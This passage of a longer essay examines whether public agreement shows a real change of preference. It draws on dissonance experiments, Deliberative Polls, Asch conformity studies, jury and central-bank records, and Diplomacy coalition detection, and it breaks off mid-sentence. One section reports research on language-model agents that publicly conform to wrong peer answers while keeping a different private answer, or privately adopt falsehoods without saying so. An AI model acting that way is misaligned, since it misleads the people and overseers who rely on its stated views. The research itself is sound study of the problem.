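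Festinger and Carlsmith explain this by treating dissonance as a function of D/(D + C). D stands for the thoughts that clash with what the person said, and C for the thoughts that fit it, including any reward or threat that led them to say it. Twenty dollars is a good reason to tell a small lie, so C is large and the student feels little need to change his mind. One dollar is barely a reason, so C is small, and he can reduce the dissonance by deciding that the pegs weren't so bad.

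By the same reasoning, the harder the department head pushes Dev beyond what is needed to make him give in, the less he should come to like June. Suppose D is 40, the distance between September and June in his ranking, and the only thing that fits with his yes is her displeasure. The theory has no real units, so only the direction of the result is meaningful. If her displeasure weighs 12 with him, just over the 10 needed to make him give in, the ratio is 40/52, or 0.77. If it weighs 30, the ratio falls to 40/70, or 0.57. Kelman's students, who held to the powerful speaker's opinion only under surveillance, behaved much as this theory would predict.

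There are reasons to be careful with the 1959 result. Each group contained only 20 people, after the researchers had dropped 11 of the original 71. Two of those 11 had told the woman that the tasks were really boring, and a third had demanded her phone number so that he could explain. All three were in the one-dollar group and were probably among the least convinced. If each had rated the tasks at −2, including them would have lowered that group's average from 1.35 to 0.91.

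A much larger test has since cast doubt on the dissonance explanation. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had participants write essays against their own views. Some felt free to refuse and others did not. Dissonance theory predicts more change among those who felt free, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote, but the researchers found no significant difference. People who argued against their own view still shifted more than people who wrote a neutral essay.

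An older idea may explain the change better. Janis and King proposed in the 1950s that people who have to improvise a case for the other side think up new arguments and persuade themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith rejected this explanation for their own experiment because recordings showed that the one-dollar students argued no harder than the twenty-dollar students. But the explanation fits the essay results, and it would also apply to meetings. If Dev has to explain the June launch to his team, he will look for good things to say about June, and he may find some. Under this explanation, heavy pressure wouldn't protect his old opinion, although dissonance theory predicts that it would.

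There is also evidence that choosing between unattractive options can make people like the one they choose. In *Free choice and cognitive dissonance revisited*, Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper (1999) had 13-year-olds choose between posters. When the choice was difficult and neither poster was very appealing, the children's rating of the one they picked rose a lot, though part of any such rise can be a statistical artefact of rating things before and after a choice. A person who makes a concession is often in a similar position, picking the better of two outcomes they didn't want.

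Someone who concedes in a meeting can later come to prefer what they agreed to. On Monday, Dev agrees to June, although he values it at 60 and September at 100. By Friday he has announced June to his team and defended it twice, and he values June at 85 and September at 80. If a colleague now asks which month he prefers, he will truthfully answer June. His preference changed after the agreement and partly because of it, so it would be wrong to conclude that the meeting persuaded him.

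The change also makes the agreement more stable. He would now switch only to an alternative worth more than 85 to him, instead of one worth more than 60. If he originally gave in to pressure despite having an alternative worth 70, then once June is worth more than 70 to him, he will still support the June launch even if the department head leaves in April.

### What happens when nobody has to reach a deal

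In a negotiation, a person who changes position may only be trying to get a deal. *Deliberative Polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed with colleagues, removes most of that motive. The organisers interview a random sample of the public about a policy, usually 130 to 350 people (List 2017, *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*). They then send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another (Fishkin and Mansbridge 2017, *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy*). At the end they answer the original questions again.

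Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't need to agree on anything. They don't lose a deal by keeping their opinions, so they have no reservation value to protect and little reason to trade favours. Fishkin writes in Cato Unbound's *Dissensus on Consensus* that Deliberative Polls deliberately avoid promoting consensus. He uses confidential questionnaires because a group that is supposed to agree puts social pressure on its members, which distorts what they report. People looking for common ground can also overlook a real conflict of interest. Fishkin wants people to form their preferences by talking and then settle the matter by vote.

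In his account, opinions change significantly in more than two thirds of cases, and the people who become better informed drive the changes. Opinions within a group don't consistently converge. This is some evidence against simple conformity, which should usually make them converge.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion may change how people's rankings relate to one another even when it changes them without making them more alike. List distinguishes agreement on which option is best from agreement on what the dispute is about, which he calls a *meta-consensus*. Members of a group might never agree on an energy policy but come to agree that they are all trading the economy against the environment, and on where each policy lies between the two.

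Suppose Dev is meeting with two colleagues, Mira and Tom, to choose a launch month from March, June and September. He arrives ranking June last because he associates it with the annual audit. During the discussion, all three come to see the choice as one between launching early and testing for longer, with June in the middle. Dev wants long testing above all, and June allows more of it than March does, so he moves June from third place to second.

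| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's ranking | March, June, September | March, June, September |
| Tom's ranking | June, September, March | June, September, March |
| Dev's ranking | September, March, June | September, June, March |
| March or June? | March, 2–1 | June, 2–1 |
| June or September? | June, 2–1 | June, 2–1 |
| September or March? | September, 2–1 | September, 2–1 |

In votes before the discussion, March beats June, June beats September, and September beats March, so the result depends on the order of voting. If the chair puts September against March first and then the winner against June, June wins. If the chair starts with June against September, March wins.

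After the discussion, June beats both of the other options whatever the order of the votes, although all three people have kept their first choices. Their rankings are now *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With such rankings and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite always wins under majority rule, and nobody can gain by voting insincerely. The votes are therefore a better guide to what people privately want.

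If Dev now says, "All right, June," he is conceding, because he still prefers September. But he has also changed his mind about June, which he used to rank below March. An observer who asked only for his first choice would miss the change.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean looked for this effect in nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings would fit on a single line. This share tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more for issues that people hadn't thought much about, such as energy provision in Texas, than for familiar ones, such as the future of the Australian monarchy. It also rose more among participants who did better on factual questions afterwards.

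We would expect this pattern if people had been forming preferences they previously lacked. But List acknowledges that participants may simply be copying the rankings of opinion leaders whose own preferences happen to be single-peaked. The link with factual knowledge is evidence against mere copying, though attentive people may both remember more facts and listen more closely to whoever is leading the discussion. The practical benefit may be modest, since List reports that voting circles seem to be rare even without deliberation.

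People who are open to persuasion can also be manipulated. List describes a theorem about procedures that turn one set of rankings into another. Two of its five conditions are that people who agree unanimously should go on agreeing, and that a person's new ranking of any two options should depend only on how everyone previously ranked those two. With three or more options, the only procedure that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. List thinks the condition about pairs is too strict, because people reasonably learn from what others say about a third option. But without that condition, participants can influence one another by misreporting their preferences. Mira could pretend to hate September to make June look like a generous compromise. If Dev believes her and comes to like June, his change of preference is real, even though a bargaining move caused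 it.

### Average shifts and unequal influence

The before-and-after totals of a Deliberative Poll show how a group's opinion shifted, but not how many people changed their minds or why. If support for a wind farm rises from 40 people in a hundred to 60, 20 people may have changed their minds in its favour, or 35 may have while 15 went the other way. Some may have been swayed by the briefing, others by sympathy for a farmer who would lose his view or by trust in a confident retired engineer. Some polls include a comparison group that doesn't take part, which can show that the event made a difference, but not whether the discussion or the reading was responsible.

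In a criticism included in Fishkin and Mansbridge's collection, Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton argue that "inequality is always in the room". If the more advantaged participants dominate the discussion, the final opinions will reflect their advantage and may not represent what the others think.

A confidential questionnaire solves only part of this problem. It lets people who agreed aloud with the engineer report that they still disagree, but it doesn't help with someone who now sincerely shares his opinion because he sounded like he ought to be right. Her ranking has changed, so this is a preference change rather than compliance, but it didn't come from the weighing of reasons that deliberative democrats hope for.

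Alice Siu replies to this criticism in the same collection with data from Deliberative Polls held online and face to face. She examined who talks most, who most influences the results and who gives reasons for their positions, and found much less distortion than the critics expect. Fishkin's point that better-informed participants drive the changes supports her conclusion. However, people who learn a lot in a weekend may differ from the rest in other ways, such as education. Fishkin and Mansbridge, who favour deliberation, say that nobody has yet systematically studied inequality under different designs, and call for controlled experiments.

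Siu's evidence is a good reason to doubt that domination explains most of what happens in these polls, but it is much weaker evidence about an ordinary meeting. The polls have moderators, balanced briefings and confidential answers, while Dev has to answer aloud in front of a department head who will remember who blocked June.

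## The view that agreement can hide an unchanged preference

Dev could say "All right, June" in front of the department head and still prefer September. Many social psychologists and some economists who study politics think people do this so often that public agreement is poor evidence of what anyone wants. Before inferring anything from Dev's agreement, they would ask what he would have risked by saying something else.

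### One man and three lines

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed young men a line and asked them to say aloud which of three other lines was the same length. People who did this alone hardly ever made a mistake. But in a typical group of eight, seven were working for Asch, and on 12 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the only real participant answered.

Asch (1951), in *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments*, found that participants still answered correctly 68% of the time and 26% never followed the group. In the other third or so of their answers, though, they denied something they could plainly see.

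Asch (1955) reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that when one other person at the table gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. They also made far fewer errors when they could write their answers down instead of saying them aloud. An ally may reassure people that they are seeing correctly, but writing an answer in private changes only who will know about it. So at least some of the people who yielded aloud must have known the right answer.

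Asch (1952), in *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments*, describes interviewing each participant straight after the session and explaining the experiment only towards the end of the interview. Some who had yielded said they had seen the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out, which Asch called distortion of action. Others had decided that the group must be right, or hadn't noticed its influence on them, which he called distortion of judgment. So even in the best-known experiment on conformity, some of the people who gave in had changed their minds. Their accounts were not perfectly reliable, though, because those who yielded tended to underestimate how often they had done it.

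The basic result has held up. FORRT's *Conformity*, an open-science network's guide to replications, describes an experiment by Franzen and Mader (2023) in which 210 participants each faced five confederates. Without payment for accuracy, participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time. When each correct answer earned a Swiss franc, the rate fell to 25%. The payment evidently led some people to say what they saw, though many others still didn't.

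### Two reasons to follow a group

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard named the two forces that Asch's participants had felt. *Informational influence* leads people to treat what others say as evidence about the world. *Normative influence* leads them to do what others expect, for example to win approval or avoid ridicule. If three experienced colleagues prefer June, Dev may reasonably suspect that they have spotted a problem with September, and his ranking may change. If he only fears their irritation, refusing becomes more unpleasant for him (P rises), but his ranking stays the same.

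Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence would weaken when nobody could tell who had given which answer. In their version of the line experiment, participants who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made fewer errors than those who answered face to face, though they still made some. Offering a prize to the most accurate groups roughly doubled the errors, even though each error hurt the group's chances.

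They also expected people to resist the group more after committing to an answer of their own, and participants who wrote down their judgment before hearing the others did give in much less. Commitment can mislead an observer too. After arguing for September for an hour, Dev might privately come to prefer June but keep refusing it because he doesn't want to look inconsistent.

Besides compliance and internalization, Kelman described a third process, *identification*, in which a person accepts an opinion because it goes with a relationship they value. In his 1958 experiment, students who had heard the attractive speaker reported a changed opinion even when the speaker wouldn't see their answers. Most of the change had gone by the last questionnaire, filled in later and in a different setting. If Dev backs June because Mira does and he admires her, he would also choose June in a confidential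 survey. His preference has changed, but it may change back if he and Mira fall out.

### How silence spreads

The economist Timur Kuran explains preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argues that people deciding what to say in public weigh its effect on the outcome and on their reputation, as well as the satisfaction of speaking their minds. In a large group one voice hardly affects the outcome, so they weigh the other two against each other.

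Objecting does less damage to a person's reputation when more people object. The first person to object to June attracts all of the department head's displeasure, while the tenth attracts hardly any. Each colleague who keeps quiet therefore leaves the next one facing more damage for objecting. An organised coalition can increase this damage on purpose, but it can also stay high without anyone planning it.

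Suppose ten colleagues all privately oppose June. The first will object even if nobody else does, the second will object once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. Each objection prompts the next until all ten have spoken. If the second colleague were slightly more timid and waited for two objections, the first would object and nobody would follow. Nine of the ten would seem content with June, even though all ten still oppose it.

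Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. The explanation is hard to test because, after a government falls, people have new reasons to claim that they always opposed it. Kuran also argued that long silence can change private preferences. People who never hear the case against a policy have less reason to doubt it, and the children of those who only pretended to like it may sincerely support it.

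### A model with two opinions for each person

Most mathematical models of opinion give each person one opinion and so can't represent someone who thinks one thing and says another. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, give each person two. Person i has a private opinion yᵢ and an expressed opinion ŷᵢ, and the expressed one is a mixture:

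ŷᵢ(t) = φᵢ · yᵢ(t) + (1 − φᵢ) · ŷ_avg(t − 1)

Here ŷ_avg is the average opinion that the people around person i expressed one step earlier. The weight φᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how well person i resists pressure to conform.

Let 1 mean firmly for September and 0 mean firmly for June. If Dev's private opinion is 0.9, the group's average is 0.1 and φ is 0.4, he expresses

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

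and his colleagues hear someone who leans slightly towards June. They can't work backwards from 0.42 unless they know φ. If φ were 0.8, the same words would come from a private opinion of 0.5, and if φ were 1, Dev would simply mean what he said.

Private opinions change as well:

yᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ · [wᵢᵢ · yᵢ(t) + Σ wᵢⱼ · ŷⱼ(t)] + (1 − λᵢ) · yᵢ(0)

The sum runs over everyone else. The weights w add up to 1 and represent how much attention person i gives to their own opinion and to each of the others. The parameter λᵢ is how open that person is to influence. Suppose Dev's λ is 0.5 and he gives half his attention to his own opinion. After one round his private opinion falls from 0.9 to 0.5 × (0.45 + 0.05) + 0.45 = 0.70. He learns only from what the others express, so if they are hiding doubts about June too, he shifts towards an opinion that nobody in the room holds.

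Ye and colleagues use the model to represent Asch's participants. The correct belief is 1, and the confederates always express 0. The table shows where a participant in a group of eight ends up if he gives half his attention to his own view, using 0.1 and 0.9 as the low and high values of λ and φ.

| Participant | Openness λ | Resistance φ | Private belief | Expressed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
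| Independent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Yields in action only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Yields in judgment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The two men who yield sound almost the same, although one is nearly certain that the group is wrong. Ye and colleagues chose their ranges for λ and φ from Asch's own descriptions of each type, so the match shows that the model can represent all three types, but not that it can predict who will yield. The model also has no reservation value, so it would represent someone who accepts June as a fair compromise, under no pressure, as a conformist.

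With some openness, some stubbornness and some pressure in everyone, expressed opinions in the model always end up closer together than private ones. If everybody responds to the same overall average, the private spread is at least the expressed spread divided by

κ = 1 − (φ_min / φ_max) · (1 − φ_max)

where φ_min and φ_max belong to the least and the most resistant members. If φ is 0.4 for everyone, κ is also 0.4, and private opinions are at least two and a half times as far apart as the expressed ones. The formula is much less useful when people differ. In a simulation with 18 people whose resistance ran from 0.20 to 0.94, expressed opinions spanned 0.161 and the formula guaranteed a private spread of only 0.163. The true figure was 0.346.

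### Jurors who would have voted the other way

Researchers can compare a jury's formal agreement with what its members wanted. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, in 2000 and 2001. After the trial, the jurors reported what verdict they would have reached alone.

Of these jurors, 351, or 10%, would have gone against the majority of their jury. Only 82 of them were *holdouts*, who kept objecting when most of the others agreed, and so prevented a verdict. The other 269 went along. (The article's summary puts the dissenters at over a third of jurors, and Ye and colleagues repeat this, but the article's own counts show that the larger figure belongs to juries: 38% of them included at least one such juror.)

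Jurors who favoured acquittal held out more often (35%) than those who favoured conviction (12.5%). That makes sense if people will put up with more pressure to prevent what they see as the worse mistake.

Some of the 269 jurors were probably convinced dissenters whom the others silenced. On seven-point scales, the 269 gave higher ratings than majority jurors to how far one or two people had dominated the discussion (4.4 against 3.7). But many seem to have been unsure. As a group, the 269 had been less certain at the first vote (5.3 against 5.7) and had found it less easy to make up their own minds (3.5 against 4.6). More than 40% of them had changed their minds during deliberations, compared with about a quarter of the other jurors. An unsure person who joins the majority may be treating its opinion as evidence.

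Waters and Hans suggest that a juror may also vote to convict because she thinks the law requires it, even though she thinks the law is unfair. She has then voted against her personal wishes without giving in to anyone in the room. Some jurors may also have thought the question was about their view before the discussion, in which case a juror whom the others had really persuaded would count as a hidden dissenter.

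### Central bankers who objected and then voted yes

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, keeps transcripts of its discussions as well as a record of its votes. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the two for 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. Voting members disagreed with his proposed interest rate in 11.8% of the 728 cases where they voiced a preference. When it came to the formal vote they dissented in only 7.5% of 732 cases. The vote also covered the committee's stated leaning towards raising or cutting rates in future, and voting members had voiced disagreement with his proposals on that 19.1% of the time. (The article originally gave 28% for disagreement over the rate, which Meade later corrected.)

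These members objected openly in the meeting and then voted yes. Meade suggests that a member may dissent formally only when the disagreement is large, or may worry that many dissents would weaken the institution. Others may feel that the chairman deserves support because he has to defend the decision in Congress. A member who votes yes for these reasons has made a concession, and might do so even if nobody would hold a dissent against them.

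Another of Meade's comparisons gives slight evidence of pressure. Members without a vote at that meeting disagreed aloud about the rate more often than voting members (19.3% against 11.8%). But the nonvoters were all presidents of regional banks, while the voters included the governors in Washington, so the two groups may have differed in their opinions as well as in their freedom to voice them.

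Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found a dissent rate of 40% in the justices' private conference votes and 9% in their official decisions. Anyone who read only the published results of either body would have underestimated how much its members disagreed, and could not have told whether fear, courtesy or a small difference of opinion explained the gap.

### Tiredness and deadlines

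Late agreements are suspect because people who have argued for hours may say yes just to go home, but a deadline can also lead someone who isn't tired to agree late. In 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker showed that bargainers in laboratory experiments often settled in the last seconds before time ran out. A negotiator who deliberately holds firm and drops their demands at the end would also settle this late. A 1998 meta-analysis by Alice Stuhlmacher, Treena Gillespie and Matthew Champagne found that negotiators concede more when time pressure is high. Conceding near a deadline can be sensible, because the chance of a better offer is shrinking, and it needn't involve tiredness or fear.

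Whether Dev gives in depends on whether the clock limits what he loses by refusing or adds to it. Suppose the attractive alternative is worth 70 to him, June is worth 60, and he loses 4 points for each further hour in the meeting. He gives in once P, his loss from holding out, reaches 10. If the meeting has to end in two hours, he loses 8 by holding out and can refuse. If the chair announces that nobody leaves until they agree, and Dev expects this to take three hours, he would lose 12, so he says yes. A fixed finishing time can therefore help a tired holdout keep refusing, as long as the group accepts that it may finish without a deal.

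American judges face this problem when a jury reports that it is stuck. In *Allen v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed a judge to tell jurors in the minority to ask themselves whether their doubt was reasonable when so many equally honest and intelligent jurors did not share it. Lawyers call this an Allen charge, or a dynamite charge. In *Jenkins v. United States* (1965), the Court reversed a conviction because the judge had told the jurors they had to reach a decision.

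Deutsch and Gerard's distinction helps explain why the Allen charge is controversial. Taken literally, the charge appeals to informational influence, because eleven people's opinion is some evidence about whether a doubt is reasonable. But it also singles out the minority to reconsider, and it comes from the judge, the most powerful person in the courtroom. Saul Kassin, Vicki Smith and William Tulloch published an experiment in 1990 in which mock jurors in the minority felt more pressure after hearing such an instruction and were more likely to change their votes.

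There is less evidence that ordinary tiredness wears jurors down. In Waters and Hans's data, jurors who went along with the majority felt only slightly less strongly than majority jurors that they had enough time to express their views (6.1 against 6.4 out of 7).

### AI agents that give in

Several 2026 papers test for hidden disagreement in groups of language models. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used factual questions with an unstated intermediate step. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that its capital is Madrid. After answering correctly, a model saw three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, and then answered again.

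At that moment Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model is inclined to produce. They looked for the step that nobody had mentioned, such as "Spain". For cases where the model had given in, the trace score below is how much more often that step appeared among the top 100 candidate words than an unrelated step did. They also repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it.

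| Model | Gave in | Trace | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

All four models still showed traces of the original premise after yielding, although Llama showed almost none when its first answer was visible. The smaller Qwen model rarely yielded when its earlier answer was visible and nearly always did when it wasn't. Deutsch and Gerard's participants similarly resisted the group once they had written down an answer.

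Ni and Zou stress that a trace of a premise is not a belief. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, so a model may work out "Spain" again whatever it answers, just as Dev can follow the argument for September without preferring it. An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. When Ni and Zou strengthened the original premise inside the models, the original answer came back in up to 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. Strengthening the premise had no such effect in Gemma and Llama.

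YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tested eight models for *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but each thinks the others accept it. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 agents had instructions to oppose a policy privately. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents conformed in the discussion, counting neutral remarks as conforming. Their instructions also described the others as supportive and encouraged them to fit in, but 52% to 92% still conformed without those lines.

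After the discussion, YS asked three of the models to estimate what share of members privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimates were 66%, 49% and 42%. When one agent then objected openly and asked whether it was the only one, opposition rose substantially in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o but in no more than 26% with any other model. Kuran's cascades seem harder to start among these agents than among people.

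In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model separately judge the same case, such as whether a bank should let a suspicious transfer proceed. The copies then read vague comments that hinted at a wrong decision, decided publicly, and guessed what the others had privately decided. Across nine models and 480 cases, accuracy fell by 13 to 48 percentage points, and 56% to 77% of the guesses about the others were wrong.

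Showing the agents one another's original decisions repaired 62% to 100% of the cases in which an agent had abandoned a correct answer. But those decisions are also evidence about the case, so Sheshanarayana and colleagues do not claim that mistaken beliefs about the others caused the errors. The agents gave their private judgments only before reading the comments, so some may have kept those judgments while deciding differently in public, and others may have been convinced by the comments.

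### Changes of mind that nobody voices

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found a gap in the opposite direction. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some groups one or three of them kept insisting on a false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer.

With three such attackers, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. Most agents that had privately adopted it either hedged or didn't mention it in the chat. Agents that still gave the true answer privately endorsed the false one in only 2.3% of their turns, so there was very little of the compliance that Asch observed. Someone who read only the chat would have thought the group was resisting.

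This result may differ from Ni and Zou's because of the set-ups. Ni and Zou's agents faced a unanimous group and had to state an answer. In Huang and colleagues' chat, the attackers were a minority, and an agent could change its answer without announcing it. Huang and colleagues cite research on people in which persistent minorities changed private judgments more than public behaviour.

The four papers also mean different things by "private". YS writes the private view into an agent's instructions, so an agent that conforms may only be following one instruction over another. Ni and Zou's internal trace doesn't require asking the agent anything, but it captures only one of the factors behind an answer. Huang and colleagues use a reply that the other agents can't see. This comes closest to what private means for a person, though how the agent is asked can change its reply. When Huang and colleagues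 asked again, explicitly for the agent's own view, the agents kept 86% of their false answers.

Even that reply may not reveal a lasting opinion. Huang and colleagues treat an agent's state as the text it is given, which in their experiment included the last five rounds of the chat. Without the chat, the same model would probably not have given the false answer, since only 0.2% of the agents gave it before the discussion began. Dev keeps his opinion of September after the meeting, but for an agent of this kind, someone has to decide which text counts as its private situation.

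### How much a public yes proves

Hidden disagreement is common when refusing has bad consequences, the others are unanimous and everyone has to answer aloud. Dev's meeting was close to this. But we can't use the rates from the experiments to estimate how likely he was to be hiding disagreement. Dev could have been making a sensible concession to keep a deal, whereas Asch's participants had no deal to lose by disagreeing.

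In the jury figures, about 8% of the jurors who did not hold out would have decided differently alone, so anyone who assumed that a given one of them secretly opposed the majority would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The share is presumably higher among jurors who argued for one verdict and then voted for the other, which is closer to what Dev did, but some of those jurors will also have changed their minds.

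Most of the experiments, with people and with AI, also use questions that have a right answer. Asch could measure the lines, so he could be confident that a man who chose the wrong one had either misjudged it or misreported it. No similar measurement can show whether September is better for Dev.

Supporters of this view can also make it impossible to refute. If Dev says in confidence that he now prefers June, they can reply that he doesn't trust the promise of confidentiality, or that he is fooling himself. Either might be true, but if they dismiss every such answer this way, they can't learn from the answers whether anyone's preference has changed.

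A more careful version does make a prediction that could fail. If someone yielded only because of pressure, they should return to their old position when the pressure is removed. Asch's participants behaved this way as a group when they could write their answers down. Suppose the department head leaves the room, promises never to ask who said what, and lets the team vote again on paper, and Dev believes her. If he now rejects June, pressure probably made him accept it earlier. If he still accepts June, he may have been conceding all along, or he may have come to prefer it.

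## The view that agreements should be judged by what coalition partners do

Even a secret vote is only another statement from Dev, which a sceptic can also doubt. An observer could instead wait to see whether he keeps the agreement by lending his testers to the June launch or breaks it by keeping them busy elsewhere. On this view, a coalition consists of the people who keep their agreements with one another, whatever they said in the meeting. Dev gives up very little by saying yes, and nobody can inspect his private ranking, but his colleagues can check how many testers he has lent.

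Testing this idea requires many agreements, the conversations that led to them, and a clear record of who kept them. Offices seldom have such records, but every online game of Diplomacy, a board game, produces them.

### A game of promises that nobody has to keep

Seven players each command one of Europe's great powers, starting in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which can sustain one army or fleet, and a player who captures 18 of them wins. There are no dice. When units fight over a province, the larger force wins and a tie goes to the defender, so one army can dislodge another only if a second unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player.

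In the game Diplomacy, players negotiate before each move, mostly in private pairs, but no rule makes them keep their promises. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, so nobody can wait to see whether a partner has complied. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) reproduces an exchange in which Germany offers to support its ally Austria in a joint campaign. Austria replies, "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and thanks Germany, then invades German territory.

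In the game Diplomacy, an observer can compare each promise with the order that followed it. The game is less useful for studying changes of preference, because every player wants to win from start to finish. When Austria turns on Germany, it is still pursuing the same goal.

### Finding the agreements

*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a coalition as a set of honoured agreements. Each agreement names one unit from each of two players and an order for each unit. For example, two players might agree that Italy's fleet in the Ionian Sea will sail to the Eastern Mediterranean while Austria's army in Serbia marches into Bulgaria. A player can have agreements with several partners at once, so the agreements need not divide the players into separate camps.

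Players reach these agreements informally, and may discuss a dozen possibilities before finishing with "fine by me". To work out what they settled on, Kulkarni and colleagues use a language model that predicts each unit's next order. It is part of CICERO, a system that Meta built to play Diplomacy and presented in 2022. The researchers compare the model's predictions before and after the two players' conversation. If the predicted chance that the Italian fleet will sail east rises from, say, 15% to 80%, the players have probably agreed on that move. The researchers use a simple classifier to decide, based on the probability of the most likely order before and after the conversation and how widely the predictions were spread over other orders.

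Unrelated talk can also shift the predictions. To filter out such cases, the method uses the language model GPT-4o to list the places the players mentioned, and ignores units whose likely orders involve none of them. It also ignores pairs of players who are too far apart to cooperate.

Kulkarni and colleagues labelled five games by hand and found agreements in 444 of 16,962 possible cases. They used part of this sample to compare three methods. In the table, precision is the share of reported agreements that were real, recall is the share of real agreements that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

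| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Predicted orders alone | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Both combined | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Even the combined method missed about half of the real agreements, and more than a third of the agreements it reported were false alarms. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and CICERO is older, so a current language model might do much better on its own.

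In a collection of 140 online games, the combined method detected 11,008 agreements, and the players carried out 8,344 of them, or 76%. That is too high an estimate of how often Diplomacy players keep their promises, because many of the detected agreements were probably not agreements. The method also looks for the order a player seems most likely to give, so someone who had intended that move all along would appear to have kept a promise.

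### Which agreements hold

The second stage scores each agreement. For player i and an agreement α, the score is

wtᵢ(α) = Vᵢ(α) · Bᵢ(α)

Here Vᵢ is how valuable the agreement is to player i, and Bᵢ is how strongly player i believes that the partner will comply. To estimate Vᵢ, Kulkarni and colleagues sample likely orders for all seven players on the assumption that both partners keep the deal. They then average the value of the resulting positions, as CICERO estimates it. Bᵢ comes from the partner's predicted orders, given only the conversation between the two of them, because player i doesn't know what the partner has promised to anyone else. An outside observer multiplies the two players' scores:

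wt(α) = wtᵢ(α) · wtⱼ(α)

The table applies this to the deal between Italy and Austria, using invented numbers, and compares the deal with different orders for the same two units.

| Orders | Value to Italy | Italy's belief in Austria | Value to Austria | Austria's belief in Italy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet to Eastern Mediterranean, army to Bulgaria | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
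| Fleet to Aegean Sea, army to Greece | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.050 |

(Taken literally, the printed formula for belief would count the sampled moves that fit the deal. The example uses a probability, which fits their description better.)

The first plan scores higher because Italy doubts that Austria would go through with the second, even though Italy would gain more from it. If Austria then gets a tempting chance to attack Italy, and Italy's belief in the first plan falls from 0.8 to 0.2, that plan's score drops to 0.042. This is below the alternative's score, so an observer should expect the deal to fail.

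To test the scores, Kulkarni and colleagues took 7,434 detected agreements and ranked each one against alternatives with different orders. Agreements that the players kept came first 74% of the time, and those they broke came first 26% of the time. When first place counted as 1, second place as 1/2 and so on down to fifth, kept agreements averaged 0.83 and broken ones 0.34. Ranking the agreements only by CICERO's estimate of each position's value did not separate the two groups, with averages of 0.36 for kept agreements and 0.37 for broken ones. The scores did even better on the hand-labelled games, where 94% of kept agreements and no broken ones came first, but a sample of only 18 kept agreements could produce that 94%.

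Given these results, the score is more useful for identifying agreements that players will keep than ones they will break. If players kept 76% of the 7,434 agreements, as they did in the full collection, then they kept about 90% of those that ranked first and still kept about 52% of those that didn't.

### Lies and warning signs

Earlier researchers looked for signs of bad faith in the messages themselves. Niculae and colleagues studied 249 online games and matched friendships that ended in betrayal with similar friendships that lasted. The future betrayers wrote more positively than players in the lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. A classifier that used these clues could tell the two kinds of friendship apart only 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. The victims evidently missed the signs, since they were still helping their betrayers.

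Past conduct also helped predict whether a friendship would end. Pairs who had been friends for two seasons had a 35% chance of ending the friendship, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Some of this difference may arise because unreliable partners drop out early.

In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published twelve games in which the players had marked their own messages as truthful or not. The players marked about 5% of them as lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used these games to test whether the value of an offer can expose a lie. They measured three things, again with CICERO's estimates:

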